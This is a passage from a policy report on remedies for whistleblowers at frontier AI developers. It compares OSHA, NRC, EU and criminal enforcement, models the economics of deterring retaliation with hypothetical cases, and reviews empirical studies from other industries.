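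Most of these complaints have little in common with Hanna's. According to OSHA's tables, it completed 3,649 cases in the 2023 fiscal year, and 2,688 of them came under the general workplace safety law. Only 114 came under Sarbanes-Oxley, down from 163 in 2018. In May 2026, 2023 was still the latest year on OSHA's statistics page.

Employees have rarely won outright. In 2010, the Labor Department's inspector general found that 80% of the investigations it reviewed were inadequate, many because investigators had skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses. Whistleblowers won 2% of cases, according to the press release *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program* (Common Dreams, October 2010). In the 2014 fiscal year, Safety News Alert reported, OSHA dismissed 51% of the complaints it decided, employees withdrew 22%, and the two sides settled 13%. The remaining 14% had other outcomes,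 including findings that a complaint had merit.

These shares are old, and they make the system look somewhat worse than it is. Filing a complaint is free, so OSHA receives many weak ones. Employers have good reason to settle strong complaints, and employees with good lawyers often move theirs to court. An employee who withdraws a complaint may have given up or settled privately.

OSHA's delays are harder to excuse. It took 20 months over the Exxon case, which may not be typical, but with a fifth fewer staff the agency is unlikely to have become much faster.

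The Labor Department's 2027 budget request would move 38 of the 114 staff to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would handle every statute except the general workplace safety law. Those statutes produce about 30% of complaints, so each investigator in the new office would have roughly 26 a year, compared with 31 for those who stayed at OSHA. An AI case would presumably go to the new office. A small specialist team might learn the subject faster than a large general one, provided Congress paid for people who understood it.

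### How the nuclear regulator handles retaliation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, treats retaliation as a safety problem as well as an employment dispute. If an operator punishes a worker for raising a safety concern, the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence. The worker still has to go to the Labor Department for back pay, as Marvin Hobby did in his long case against Georgia Power.

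The NRC can also act before anyone has proved that a particular dismissal was retaliation. When its staff conclude that workers are afraid to speak up, they can send the plant's operator a "chilled work environment" letter asking how it will address the problem. The Tennessee Valley Authority received one in March 2016 about its Watts Bar plant, where the NRC had found that control room operators no longer felt free to raise concerns.

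Paul Blanch, an engineer at Northeast Utilities in Connecticut, reported in the late 1980s that some instruments monitoring its reactors could fail without warning. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the company $100,000 for harassing him. The fine did not change the company much. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors at its Millstone plant were shut down, and the NRC would not let them restart without its approval. That October it ordered Northeast to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to pay for outside monitors to check that it followed the plan. In 1997 the NRC proposed a further fine of $2.1 million for many safety violations. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never restarted.

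Northeast lost far more from its idle reactors than from the fines. The NRC could demand a change in how managers treated staff because Northeast could not sell the plant's electricity until the NRC was satisfied.

A regulator with this much power can still fail to use it. George Galatis, another Millstone engineer, complained for years about how the plant handled its used fuel. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had long known about the practice and not stopped it.

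No American agency licenses frontier models, so none could keep a model off the market until its developer's staff felt free to speak. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but LawAI points out that it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state could still copy the NRC's chilled-workplace letter. OpenAI's dismissed researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to work as they used to. An official with the right to interview those colleagues could check this and require the company to respond, without first deciding whether the dismissals were lawful. The letter would put less pressure on a company than the NRC's does, because a developer could ignore it and keep selling its products.

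### Europe's directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive leaves enforcement to national courts and agencies but sets minimum rules for them. An employee has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work. The court must then presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted for duly justified reasons. Under SB 53, an employee has to do more, because she must first show that her report contributed to the harm.

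Member states must also offer interim relief while a case is pending, and full compensation for damage. They must penalise anyone who retaliates, obstructs a report, brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower or reveals her identity without permission. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but the directive sets no amounts, so they vary widely. Germany's law allows fines for retaliation of up to €50,000, or €500,000 for a company. Spain's allows fines of up to €1 million. In Ireland, retaliation is a crime that can bring a fine of €250,000 and two years in prison.

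Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. Suppose a tester in an AI company's Dublin office reports that the company skipped a safety evaluation required by the AI Act, and the company dismisses her in October. She has 21 days to ask an Irish court for interim relief. If she shows substantial grounds for her claim, the judge can order the company to take her back or keep paying her until the case ends. At trial, the burden would be on the company to justify the dismissal.

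She might not be fully compensated. Irish law caps the award for dismissing a whistleblower at five years' pay, and she could easily lose more from a dispute over whether "pay" includes unvested shares than from the cap itself. The directive also protects only reports of breaches, not of every danger. But breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, so she might have some protection for reporting a loophole that made a required test meaningless.

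None of the three national fines would matter much to a large developer. The presumption and the interim relief probably help the tester more, and neither depends on an official deciding to prosecute.

### Criminal law

Some retaliation is already a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Congress created the offence, section 1513(e) of title 18, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly harms a person, including by interfering with their job, with intent to retaliate for truthful information given to a law enforcement officer about a possible federal offence.

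Hanna's case falls outside the offence because the law's definition of a law enforcement officer covers only federal officials, and she wrote to California's Attorney General. The danger she reported also may not have been a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues write that the law would not cover a report to "an Attorney General". That seems right for a state's Attorney General but doubtful for the US Attorney General, who supervises federal prosecutions. An engineer who told the FBI that his company had lied to the Pentagon about a model would have a much better case, but his information would have to be true. A reasonable mistake would defeat the prosecution, though not his own claim under section 1102.5.

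California's offence is broader, but its fines are very small. Under section 1103 of the Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, a person who violates "this chapter" commits a misdemeanour. A manager could face up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a corporation could face a fine of up to $5,000. The chapter is Chapter 5, which includes the general whistleblower section, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. SB 53's protections are in Chapter 5.1, so section 1103 doesn't cover them.

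As a result, California punishes a company more for dismissing Ravi over a skipped test than for dismissing Hanna over a warning about a biological weapon. Both could also claim damages.

| Consequence for the company or its managers | Ravi, who reported a broken rule | Hanna, if she reported only a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty under section 1102.5 | Up to $10,000, paid to him | None |
| Penalty under section 98.6 | Up to $10,000, paid to him | Probably none |
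| Unfair competition penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation, paid to public funds | The same |
| SB 53 penalty for the retaliation | Up to $1 million, but only if it also broke the company's framework | The same |
| Misdemeanour under section 1103 | Up to a year in jail for a manager; a fine of up to $5,000 for the company | None |

The Legislature probably didn't intend this difference, and could remove most of it by extending the section 1102.5 penalty and the section 1103 offence to violations of section 1107.1.

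Prosecutors have good reasons to leave most retaliation to the civil courts. They must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the contributing-factor test doesn't apply. In a mixed-motive case like Ravi's, a manager could point to the copied transcripts and would need only to raise a reasonable doubt about why he dismissed Ravi. A prosecution can also delay the employee's lawsuit, because a manager facing charges may refuse to testify and ask the civil judge to pause the case.

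Gitau and colleagues nonetheless want Congress to add criminal penalties to the federal AI bill. An individual who knowingly and willfully retaliated could face a year in prison, or five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger to the public. The offence would cover any manager who authorised the retaliation or knowingly took part in it. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions but hope the threat of prison will be enough to deter managers, since the company can't take on that punishment for them.

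The five-year maximum is meant for aggravated cases, but it might apply to most cases because warnings about AI are usually about danger. A manager who honestly thought Ravi was careless might keep him on a sensitive project to avoid risking a criminal investigation. The requirement of wilful intent should protect that manager in court, but it may not reassure him beforehand. An offence limited to punishing someone for reporting to a public authority would be easier for managers to understand and for prosecutors to prove.

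### Fines of up to 1% of revenue

The federal AI bill has no civil penalty for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine an individual up to $10,000 per violation, and an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company that takes in $5 billion a year, the maximum would be $50 million.

A fixed fine big enough to deter a large company could bankrupt a small one. Linking the fine to revenue solves this problem. European data protection regulators already set fines this way, and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

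Companies could reasonably object that the harm to one dismissed employee doesn't grow with her employer's sales, and that the draft leaves two terms unclear. It doesn't say whether "organization" means the parent company. If it does, the maximum fine for dismissing one Google DeepMind engineer might have been $3.5 billion, based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. The draft also doesn't define a violation, so if a manager threatened Hanna in March, demoted her in April and dismissed her in May, the company could face three fines of up to 1% each.

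The Secretary could reserve the maximum fine for a company that dismissed someone to hide an imminent disaster, but the draft lists no factors for the Secretary to weigh. SB 53 ties its penalty to the severity of the violation, and section 1102.5 gives the Labor Commissioner a list of factors. Without similar guidance, a very large fine would invite a challenge under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the US Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare at an airport, because losing it would have been grossly disproportionate to his offence.

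The procedure could also be challenged. The Secretary would impose the fine after a hearing inside the Labor Department, with no jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose penalties for securities fraud this way. The department could rely on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which upheld workplace safety fines set by an agency. It is unclear which precedent a court would follow for retaliation. Congress could avoid the issue by requiring the Secretary to sue for the fine in federal court, much as SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to sue for penalties.

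Bigger fines could also make it harder for the employee to settle. A company that would have settled with Hanna for $1 million might fight for years if a finding of retaliation exposed it to a $50 million fine. Under the draft, she would receive none of the fine. But a company might instead pay her more to settle before the department reached a finding. Congress could strengthen her position by giving her part of any fine, although employers would then say she had a financial motive to complain.

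The formula also fails to penalize some of the companies it is meant for. A developer that has raised billions from investors but has not yet sold anything would owe nothing. European data protection law avoids this by setting the maximum fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher.

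## The argument that damages deter retaliation

Double back pay and fines of 1% of revenue are both based on the assumption that an employer who expects to pay for retaliating is less likely to do it. Economists usually trace this reasoning to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources another way. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

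Applied to retaliation, the argument has four steps:

1. An employer weighs costs and benefits before it punishes an employee for a report.
2. Punishing her brings the company some gain, G, such as getting rid of a critic or keeping a launch on schedule.
3. It also carries a risk. With probability p, the employee recovers damages, which cost the company D.
4. The prospect of paying therefore deters the company whenever p × D is greater than G.

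A legislature can raise D by adding remedies, or p by making it easier to sue and win. Doubling either has the same effect in the formula. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. If that is true of employers, increasing the number of employees who sue would deter more retaliation than increasing awards by the same percentage.

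### The expected cost of dismissing Hanna

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of employees who suffer retaliation sue, and that 30% of those who sue recover the full award. Then p is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Hanna's award under the federal bill, with her equity included and her back pay doubled, was $1,228,000. If the company dismisses her, its expected payout is therefore 0.09 × $1,228,000, or about $110,500, which is roughly a fifth of what it paid her in a year.

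The usual answer to a low p is a larger award. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell 1998) argues that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. To offset that chance, total damages should equal the harm multiplied by 1/p. When p is 9%, the multiplier is about 11. Hanna's net back pay, before doubling, was $614,000, so under this rule the company should pay her about $6.8 million if she wins. Since it would pay nothing in about ten cases out of eleven, it would pay an average of $614,000 per case.

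Under the 1/p rule, double back pay can substitute for punitive damages, as the National Whistleblower Center hopes, only if at least half of all victims recover. An award of eleven times the harm would also be hard to defend on appeal, because the punitive part would be about ten times the compensatory part, which is around the usual constitutional limit.

The rule also fits badly with California's requirement of malice. Law professor Calandrillo (2012) sees no justification for limiting punitive damages to morally reprehensible conduct, since their purpose is to make up for the times a defendant escaped liability. A company that removes critics quietly, with a plausible reason on file, is the most likely to escape liability, so the rule calls for the largest multiplier, but such a company also leaves the least evidence of malice.

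Even an award of $6.8 million would not always deter retaliation. On average, the company would pay only the amount of Hanna's loss, so a company that expected to gain $1 million by dismissing her would still come out ahead. That is the right result for many accidents, because the activity that causes them is useful and companies need only take its full cost into account, but retaliation has no such value. Polinsky and Shavell also mention using punitive damages to deprive people of illicit gains from malicious acts. That reason seems to suit retaliation better, and it would require an award of more than G/p, regardless of Hanna's loss.

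### Costs beyond the award

The award is only part of what a company loses by retaliating. *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) describes the argument that an injurer should also bear both sides' legal costs, since these are part of the injury's cost to society. A fee clause does roughly this when the employee wins. The company may also suffer bad publicity and lose some of the employee's colleagues, and her lawyer can demand internal messages that reveal other violations.

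The amounts below are guesses. They show how the different costs depend on what the employee does.

| Cost to the company | Assumption | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $1,228,000, in 9% of cases | $110,500 |
| Employee's legal fees | $600,000, in 9% of cases | $54,000 |
| Company's own lawyers | $400,000, in the 30% of cases where she sues | $120,000 |
| SB 53 penalty for a violation that the lawsuit reveals | $1 million, in one lawsuit in ten | $30,000 |
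| Lost customers and recruits after bad publicity | $5 million, in one lawsuit in ten | $150,000 |
| Replacing a colleague who resigns in protest | $557,000, in half of all cases | $278,500 |
| Total | | $743,000 |

On these figures, the award makes up only 15% of the total. The company pays its own lawyers even when it wins, so a right to sue has some deterrent effect even if employees usually lose. Losing an employee also costs the company money, even if nobody sues. This cost is probably higher for AI developers than for most employers, because rivals compete hard for the same researchers.

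But these other consequences are less dependable deterrents than a damages award. Customers may not care how a company treated one tester, and her colleagues may stay because their shares have not vested. The company can also avoid most of the publicity and the search through its messages by settling early or sending the case to arbitration.

### What a launch on schedule is worth

The company's gain from retaliating is even harder to estimate. If a manager only wants to get rid of someone who annoys him, an expected cost of $743,000 should be more than enough to deter a company that calculates it. But if the whistleblower's report threatens to delay a new model, the gain may be far larger.

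Anthropic's revenue, used here only as an example, gives some idea of the size of the biggest developers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company disclosed the $81 billion figure in an SEC filing. Run-rate revenue projects recent sales over a full year, and Anthropic warned of slower growth in the same filing, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

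If a developer that large expects a new model to raise its revenue by 1%, a four-week delay would postpone about $62 million in sales. Much of that would go on computing and other costs, and some customers would buy later, so assume that the company would permanently lose a third of it, or about $20.7 million. Dismissing Hanna would then be worth about $830,000 to the company if it made the delay four percentage points less likely, which is more than the $743,000 the company expects to pay. If it made the delay 20 points less likely, it would be worth $4.1 million.

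However, a dismissal may come too late to save the launch. Hanna has already written to the Attorney General, and dismissing her might only persuade his office to read her letter more carefully. A company also has reasons to want accurate warnings, since a model that helped someone make a weapon could ruin the company. These points lower G, perhaps below zero for a company whose leaders think years ahead.

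The argument that damages deter retaliation applies less to a company that fears losing a race to a rival next month. Such a company may also gain the most if dismissing a tester who reported a problem discourages her colleagues from reporting others. If they stay silent, the company has no reason to dismiss them and faces no retaliation claim from them. Damages therefore seem most likely to deter petty retaliation, and least likely to deter retaliation where a company has a great deal to gain from silence.

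### Who decides and who pays

The formula treats the company as one decision-maker, but a manager decides to dismiss Hanna and the company pays the award. Polinsky and Shavell warned in 1998 that punitive damages against corporations often punish shareholders and customers without punishing the employees at fault any more severely. Gitau and colleagues similarly think that large funds dilute both responsibility and deterrence at AI companies. If Hanna's manager will earn a $200,000 bonus for launching on time, and the award will come out of the legal department's budget three years later, he has little personal reason not to dismiss her.

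A company can change this by requiring a lawyer's approval before anyone dismisses an employee who has recently raised a safety concern, or by cutting the pay of managers who retaliate. Personnel departments at large employers often review dismissals anyway, which also helps when a manager acts out of anger rather than calculation. The company will take these steps only if the expected cost of retaliation is large enough for its leaders to notice. Legal approval also won't help much if a founder wants the employee gone, since few in-house lawyers could refuse to approve the dismissal.

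The prospect of paying can influence employers only if they also have some idea of how likely they are to pay (p) and how much (D). Confidential settlements hide both. If Hanna settles for $900,000 and promises to keep the terms secret, her own company learns what retaliation costs but its competitors do not. The competitors' lawyers may still know roughly what such claims settle for, because the same law firms advise many employers. Hanna could also ask for more money in return for secrecy.

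If dismissal becomes more expensive, managers can retaliate in subtler ways. A company might give Hanna poor ratings, stop inviting her to meetings and assign the interesting models to somebody else. Suppose such treatment leads to a successful claim in only 2% of cases, and the award is $150,000 because she has lost no salary. The expected award is then $3,000, compared with $110,500 for dismissing her.

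Still, damages do some good even if they only make managers switch to subtler retaliation. Hanna keeps her income, her visa if she has one, and perhaps enough access to notice whether the company fixes the problem. She can also keep building a record. But if the company sidelined her to keep her away from the next model's tests, it has got most of what it wanted, and only a court order restoring her access would change that.

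### The employee's decision

An employee deciding whether to report faces a different calculation. Suppose that Hanna has just seen the test result and has not yet written her memo. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the company would retaliate if she wrote it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57% to 67% of its cases, but these came from lists of notable whistleblowers, who may have fared worse than most.

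If the company dismissed her, she would lose $1,085,000, which includes the $614,000 in net back pay and three years of lower earnings afterwards. Because she is sure she would sue, her chance of recovering damages is 30%. The company expects an average chance of 9% across everyone it might punish, since most of them never go to court. A damages remedy can therefore matter more to a determined employee than to her employer.

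She also has to consider what the report would achieve. Let b be the chance that it changes the company's decision, and V the largest sum she would give up to be certain of that change. Leaving aside any comfort she takes in having tried, she should report if b × V is greater than her expected loss. In the last row of the table, b is 10%. The last column shows a hypothetical, much more reliable system, in which she has an 80% chance of recovering exactly what she lost. For simplicity, we assume that the company pays her legal fees if she wins and that her lawyer charges nothing if she loses.

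| | No remedy | 30% chance of $1,228,000 | 80% chance of $1,085,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the company retaliates | $1,085,000 | $716,600 | $217,000 |
| Expected loss from reporting | $542,500 | $358,300 | $108,500 |
| V must be more than | $5.4 million | $3.6 million | $1.1 million |

The reliable system cuts Hanna's expected loss by four-fifths, even though its award is smaller than the doubled one, but it might not stop the company from dismissing her. If every victim sued and 80% recovered, each dismissal would cost the company about $2.6 million on average, using the earlier assumptions about fees, publicity and staff. That is less than the $4.1 million the company might gain by saving the launch. Compensation can therefore encourage employees to report even where it does not deter the employer, because it only has to cover the employee's loss, not the company's gain.

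The model doesn't account for risk being a greater burden on an individual than on a company. A large developer can treat a lawsuit as a routine expense, while Hanna may have most of her savings in the company's shares and a mortgage due each month. A 30% chance of $1,228,000 is worth $368,400 on average, but she would probably accept a much smaller guaranteed payment instead. Paid leave while her case is pending could therefore do more to persuade her than a bigger award at the end.

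Money also doesn't replace everything she might lose. AIWI followed six named insiders from technology companies, one of whom had won legal vindication but could not find work. Beri and Baker expect the social consequences to be serious in AI because the industry is tight-knit. An employee who fears that nobody will hire her again should estimate her loss at much more than $1,085,000, and a court might not award the difference.

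Most people who report do not seem to be seeking profit. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied acted partly for moral reasons. In the model, such people have a high V, and some will report regardless of what the law offers. But the remedy matters most to an employee who cares a great deal about a danger and cannot afford to lose her income.

The chance that a report works deserves as much attention as the award. At least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases involved doubts about whether anyone would act. If b rose from 10% to 20%, Hanna would need a V of $2.7 million to report with no remedy, which is less than she needs with the 30% chance of a doubled award. An Attorney General's office could encourage more reports by visibly investigating those it receives than Congress could by doubling back pay.

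Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty. They rely on work by the economist Yehonatan Givati, who found that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain and with how much the reporter stands to lose. Beri and Baker expect both to be high in AI. The reward has to stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the difference. That would keep rewards small under SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million. If California paid Hanna 30% of that maximum, and her report had a one-in-ten chance of leading to it, the reward would add only $30,000 to her expected gain from reporting.

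### When the danger is catastrophic

The damages formula depends on the whistleblower's pay, not on how dangerous the model is. Suppose a contractor on $90,000 a year finds the same result as Hanna, and the federal bill covers them both. If each loses a year's pay, Hanna's doubled award is $1,114,000 and the contractor's is $180,000. The company gains as much from silencing the contractor as from silencing Hanna, so the smaller award gives it less reason to leave the contractor alone. Two employees on the same salary would also receive the same back pay if one reported a mislabelled chart and the other reported a route to a pandemic weapon.

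The 1/p rule works only if money can measure the harm and the defendant can pay for it. A catastrophe might kill more people than the company could compensate, and no award to Hanna afterwards would help them. Limited liability makes this worse, because the company can lose only what it owns and its owners can lose only their shares, however large the disaster. The owners may therefore accept a small chance of a huge disaster in return for a likely profit, and retaliate against someone who objects.

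However, a single whistleblower's report may be worth far more than any award in this report's examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists identifying systemic risks among the things whistleblowers can do. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million when they assess regulations. By that measure, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1.3 trillion, not counting property damage. A whistleblower's report that reduced the probability of such a disaster by one in a million would be worth $1.3 million, slightly more than Hanna's doubled award.

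This changes what "harm" should mean in the 1/p rule. If dismissing Hanna also persuades her colleagues to keep quiet, the harm includes the loss of the reports they would have made. Suppose she has ten colleagues, and each has a 1% chance over the next few years of seeing something that would be worth $10 million to the public if reported. Silencing all ten would cost the public $1 million on average. Adding that to Hanna's $614,000 and multiplying by 11 gives damages of about $18 million.

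This reasoning can justify almost any award. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million reduction in risk from no reduction, and a slightly more pessimistic guess would make the award ten times larger. A court could not sensibly ask a jury to put a price on the disasters that Hanna's colleagues might have prevented. Most safety reports will also concern something minor, or a problem that the company would soon have found anyway.

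The argument is more convincing as a reason to make reporting safer than as a way of setting damages. It requires only that a useful warning be worth more than the cost of protecting the person who gives it, which is rarely above a few million dollars, so nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe. It also favours remedies granted before the launch, since an injunction that restores Hanna's access this month might still prevent harm.

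### The costs of stronger remedies

Higher awards would strengthen employers' complaint that they can't safely dismiss a poor performer who has made a report. Suppose an employer who fairly dismisses such a worker still has a 3% chance of losing. The expected damages are about $37,000 if the award is $1,228,000, and about $205,000 if it is the $6.8 million that the 1/p rule produces.

These mistakes also weaken deterrence, which depends on the difference between a company's chance of paying after retaliating and its chance of paying after acting fairly. With chances of 9% and 3%, the difference is six percentage points, so the award gives the company an incentive worth about $73,700 to act fairly, not the $110,500 it would be if companies that acted fairly never had to pay. Beri and Baker draw the same conclusion about false tips, whose harm depends on how often they succeed and not on how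 many people send them. Better evidence can raise the chance of paying after retaliating and lower the chance of paying after acting fairly, which bigger awards can't do.

Large multipliers can also overshoot because an award of $6.8 million would attract lawyers and claimants whom $1,228,000 did not. If the share of victims who sue doubled from 30% to 60%, p would rise to 18%, and the company would expect to pay about $1.2 million, twice what Hanna lost. Calandrillo, who supports punitive damages where defendants escape liability, warns that enormous awards based on moral outrage can overdeter. AI developers could respond by hiring fewer safety testers, or by preferring people who seem unlikely to complain.

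A laboratory experiment gives some support to the worry that weak employees will file reports to protect themselves from dismissal. In *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), students played employers, employees and investigators. When any report protected an employee from dismissal, more employees reported real wrongdoing, but many others reported falsely, and wrongdoing did not fall. Investigators acted on only 65% of reports, down from 93%, and the false reports did not fully explain this drop.

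Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, found a more encouraging result in a related experiment. The share of managers who embezzled fell from 41% to 8% when employees could report anonymously and managers could not take money from those who did. The main difference may be that every report in this experiment led to an investigation. That fits the point about b, since protection can't deter much if officials stop acting on reports.

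Both experiments probably exaggerate the problem of false reports. The students received an immediate reward for any report, true or false, whereas an employee under SB 53 needs reasonable cause and may wait years for damages. Such a delayed award does little to protect a researcher who expects to be dismissed soon. Fast remedies, such as injunctions and paid leave, are closer to the students' reward, so judges should examine the evidence more closely before granting them.

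The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to higher damages. Under the California statutes and the federal bill, a larger award goes only to someone who made a protected disclosure, so it gives nobody a new reason to send secrets to a newspaper or a rival. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that careful drafting can avoid trade secret violations. More reports would still mean that officials receive more details that could be dangerous, which is a reason to improve how they receive reports.

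A company might also respond by telling its staff less. In Wallmeier and Promann's experiment, 17% of managers cooperated with employees by entrusting them with money when the employees had both kinds of protection, compared with 34% when they had anonymity alone. Part of the explanation is that managers seemed to trust employees more after getting away with embezzlement.

An AI developer could do something similar by restricting dangerous test results to three or four loyal people. It would then have fewer potential whistleblowers, but also fewer people able to notice a mistake. Engineers can't fix a fault that nobody tells them about, and a developer that publishes a safety framework has to let somebody run the tests. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions".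 That seems fair for awards that repay what an employee lost, but less obviously so for an $18 million award, which could make a developer wary of letting anyone new see its test results.

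## What evidence from other industries shows

The figures in Hanna's case, such as her 30% chance of recovering damages, were assumptions. Researchers have measured similar quantities in finance, health care and workplace safety. Some have also tested whether legal protection changes how employees and employers behave.

### What happens to whistleblowers

The much-quoted figure that 82% of whistleblowers suffer retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more often than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly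 changed.

That percentage is based on fewer than 20 people, because the sample had only 27 employee whistleblowers and more than a third of them stayed anonymous. The researchers also started from frauds that had led to a shareholder lawsuit, so they left out any employee whose company listened and quietly fixed the problem.

*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) uses a much larger sample of up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Only 21% of the employees' cases involved no retaliation. The company fired the employee in more than a third of the employees' cases and harassed them in about 16%. Most companies ignored the problem, and only 6% opened an internal investigation.

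Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% found one at least as good as the last. The researchers also found that whistleblowers earned 7.3% to 8.6% less than similar colleagues at the same company, even ten years after suing. Ordinary employees bore most of this loss, while middle and senior managers lost little.

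The worked example assumed that Hanna's new job paid 28% less than her old one, which may have been too pessimistic. But the researchers estimated income from the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so they could have missed pay cuts among people who didn't move house. People with a networking profile may also have done better than people without one.

Neither study measures how likely an ordinary internal report is to lead to punishment, because everyone in them had exposed a large fraud or filed a lawsuit. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, has a similar limitation. They reviewed eight years of retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, found that over 90% involved people who had reported internally, and concluded that internal reporting is riskier than going to the government. That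 follows only if fewer than 90% of all reports are internal. If 95% are, internal reporters are the safer group. Some of the authors are lawyers who represent whistleblowers.

### How often claimants win

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* collected every decision that OSHA and the Labor Department's administrative judges made on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in roughly the law's first three years, more than 700 in total. Employees won 13 of the 361 complaints that OSHA decided (3.6%) and six of the 93 cases that judges decided. The rate did not improve afterwards. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 findings for employees and 1,211 dismissals by May 2011.

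Another 11.6% of complaints to OSHA ended in a settlement, so about 14% of the people who complained got something. The department would not release the settlement amounts. Even if every settlement paid as much as a full award, lowering Hanna's chance of recovering from 30% to 14% would raise her expected loss after retaliation from $716,600 to about $911,000.

Most employees lost before anyone decided whether their employer had punished them for whistleblowing. Judges based 95% of their rulings against employees on a missed deadline or the limits of the statute, such as which employers it covered. A third of those employees had missed the filing deadline, which was then 90 days. When judges did decide causation, they found for the employee 55.6% of the time. Employees won only six cases in total, so this must be five cases out of nine, which is weak evidence that judges favoured employees.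 OSHA found for employees in only 10.7% of the cases where it considered causation, and Moberly thinks it misapplied the burden of proof.

Moberly could not tell how many of the complaints deserved to succeed. Employees with some of the strongest complaints may have withdrawn them before a judge ruled, since almost half of those who withdrew at that stage said they were going to federal court instead. The results are also weak evidence of how much retaliation took place, since most people who suffer it never file a complaint.

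Still, the reasons for losing matter for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Congress has since doubled the Sarbanes-Oxley filing deadline to 180 days, but the AI bill would apparently give employees 90, and a generous burden of proof won't help a researcher who files on day 95. In Moberly's comparison with other laws, nuclear whistleblowers, whose warnings are perhaps the closest to Hanna's, won only four of the 140 cases that OSHA decided from 2003 to 2005. Airline whistleblowers, whose procedure the AI bill borrows, won only 9.8%.

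### Does a softer landing bring more reports?

If fear of losing their income keeps employees quiet, making a job loss less costly should bring more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety after large increases in unemployment benefits. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints can't all have been baseless.

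The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. This is consistent with the benefits working by reducing fear. The main weakness of this evidence is that unemployment benefits are not a whistleblower remedy. They help anyone who loses a job, and an employee can usually collect them within weeks without proving retaliation, whereas damages may take years.

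The amounts are also far too small to matter to most AI researchers. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, about a twelfth of Hanna's cash salary. Comparable support for her would be paid leave while her case is pending, or a private fund that lent her money against a future award. The study gives some reason to think either would encourage reports, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for someone who also stands to lose $277,000 a year in shares.

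### Do employers behave better?

The best evidence that a legal remedy changes employers' behaviour concerns the judge-made claim that California lawyers call a Tameny claim. Courts in other states adopted similar claims at different times, mostly in the 1980s, and 42 states had one by 1990. The date often depended on when a suitable case happened to reach a court, so researchers can compare injuries in states that had just adopted the claim with those in states that had not.

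Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that workplace injury rates fell by 11% to 13% after a state adopted a legal claim for retaliatory firing. They found almost the same result in data from OSHA's inspections after serious accidents and in a separate count of deaths at work. The drop began within about a year and lasted at least five years. They estimate that the spread of these claims explains about 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994.

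Statutes reduced injuries less than judge-made claims did. Laws that protected whistleblowers were followed by about 8% fewer injuries in the simplest comparison, but the result weakened when the researchers changed their method. Laws that protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury had no detectable effect. Johnson and colleagues think penalties explain the difference. Workers with judge-made claims could seek punitive damages everywhere, but only a few statutes allowed them, and those statutes reduced injuries more than the others did.

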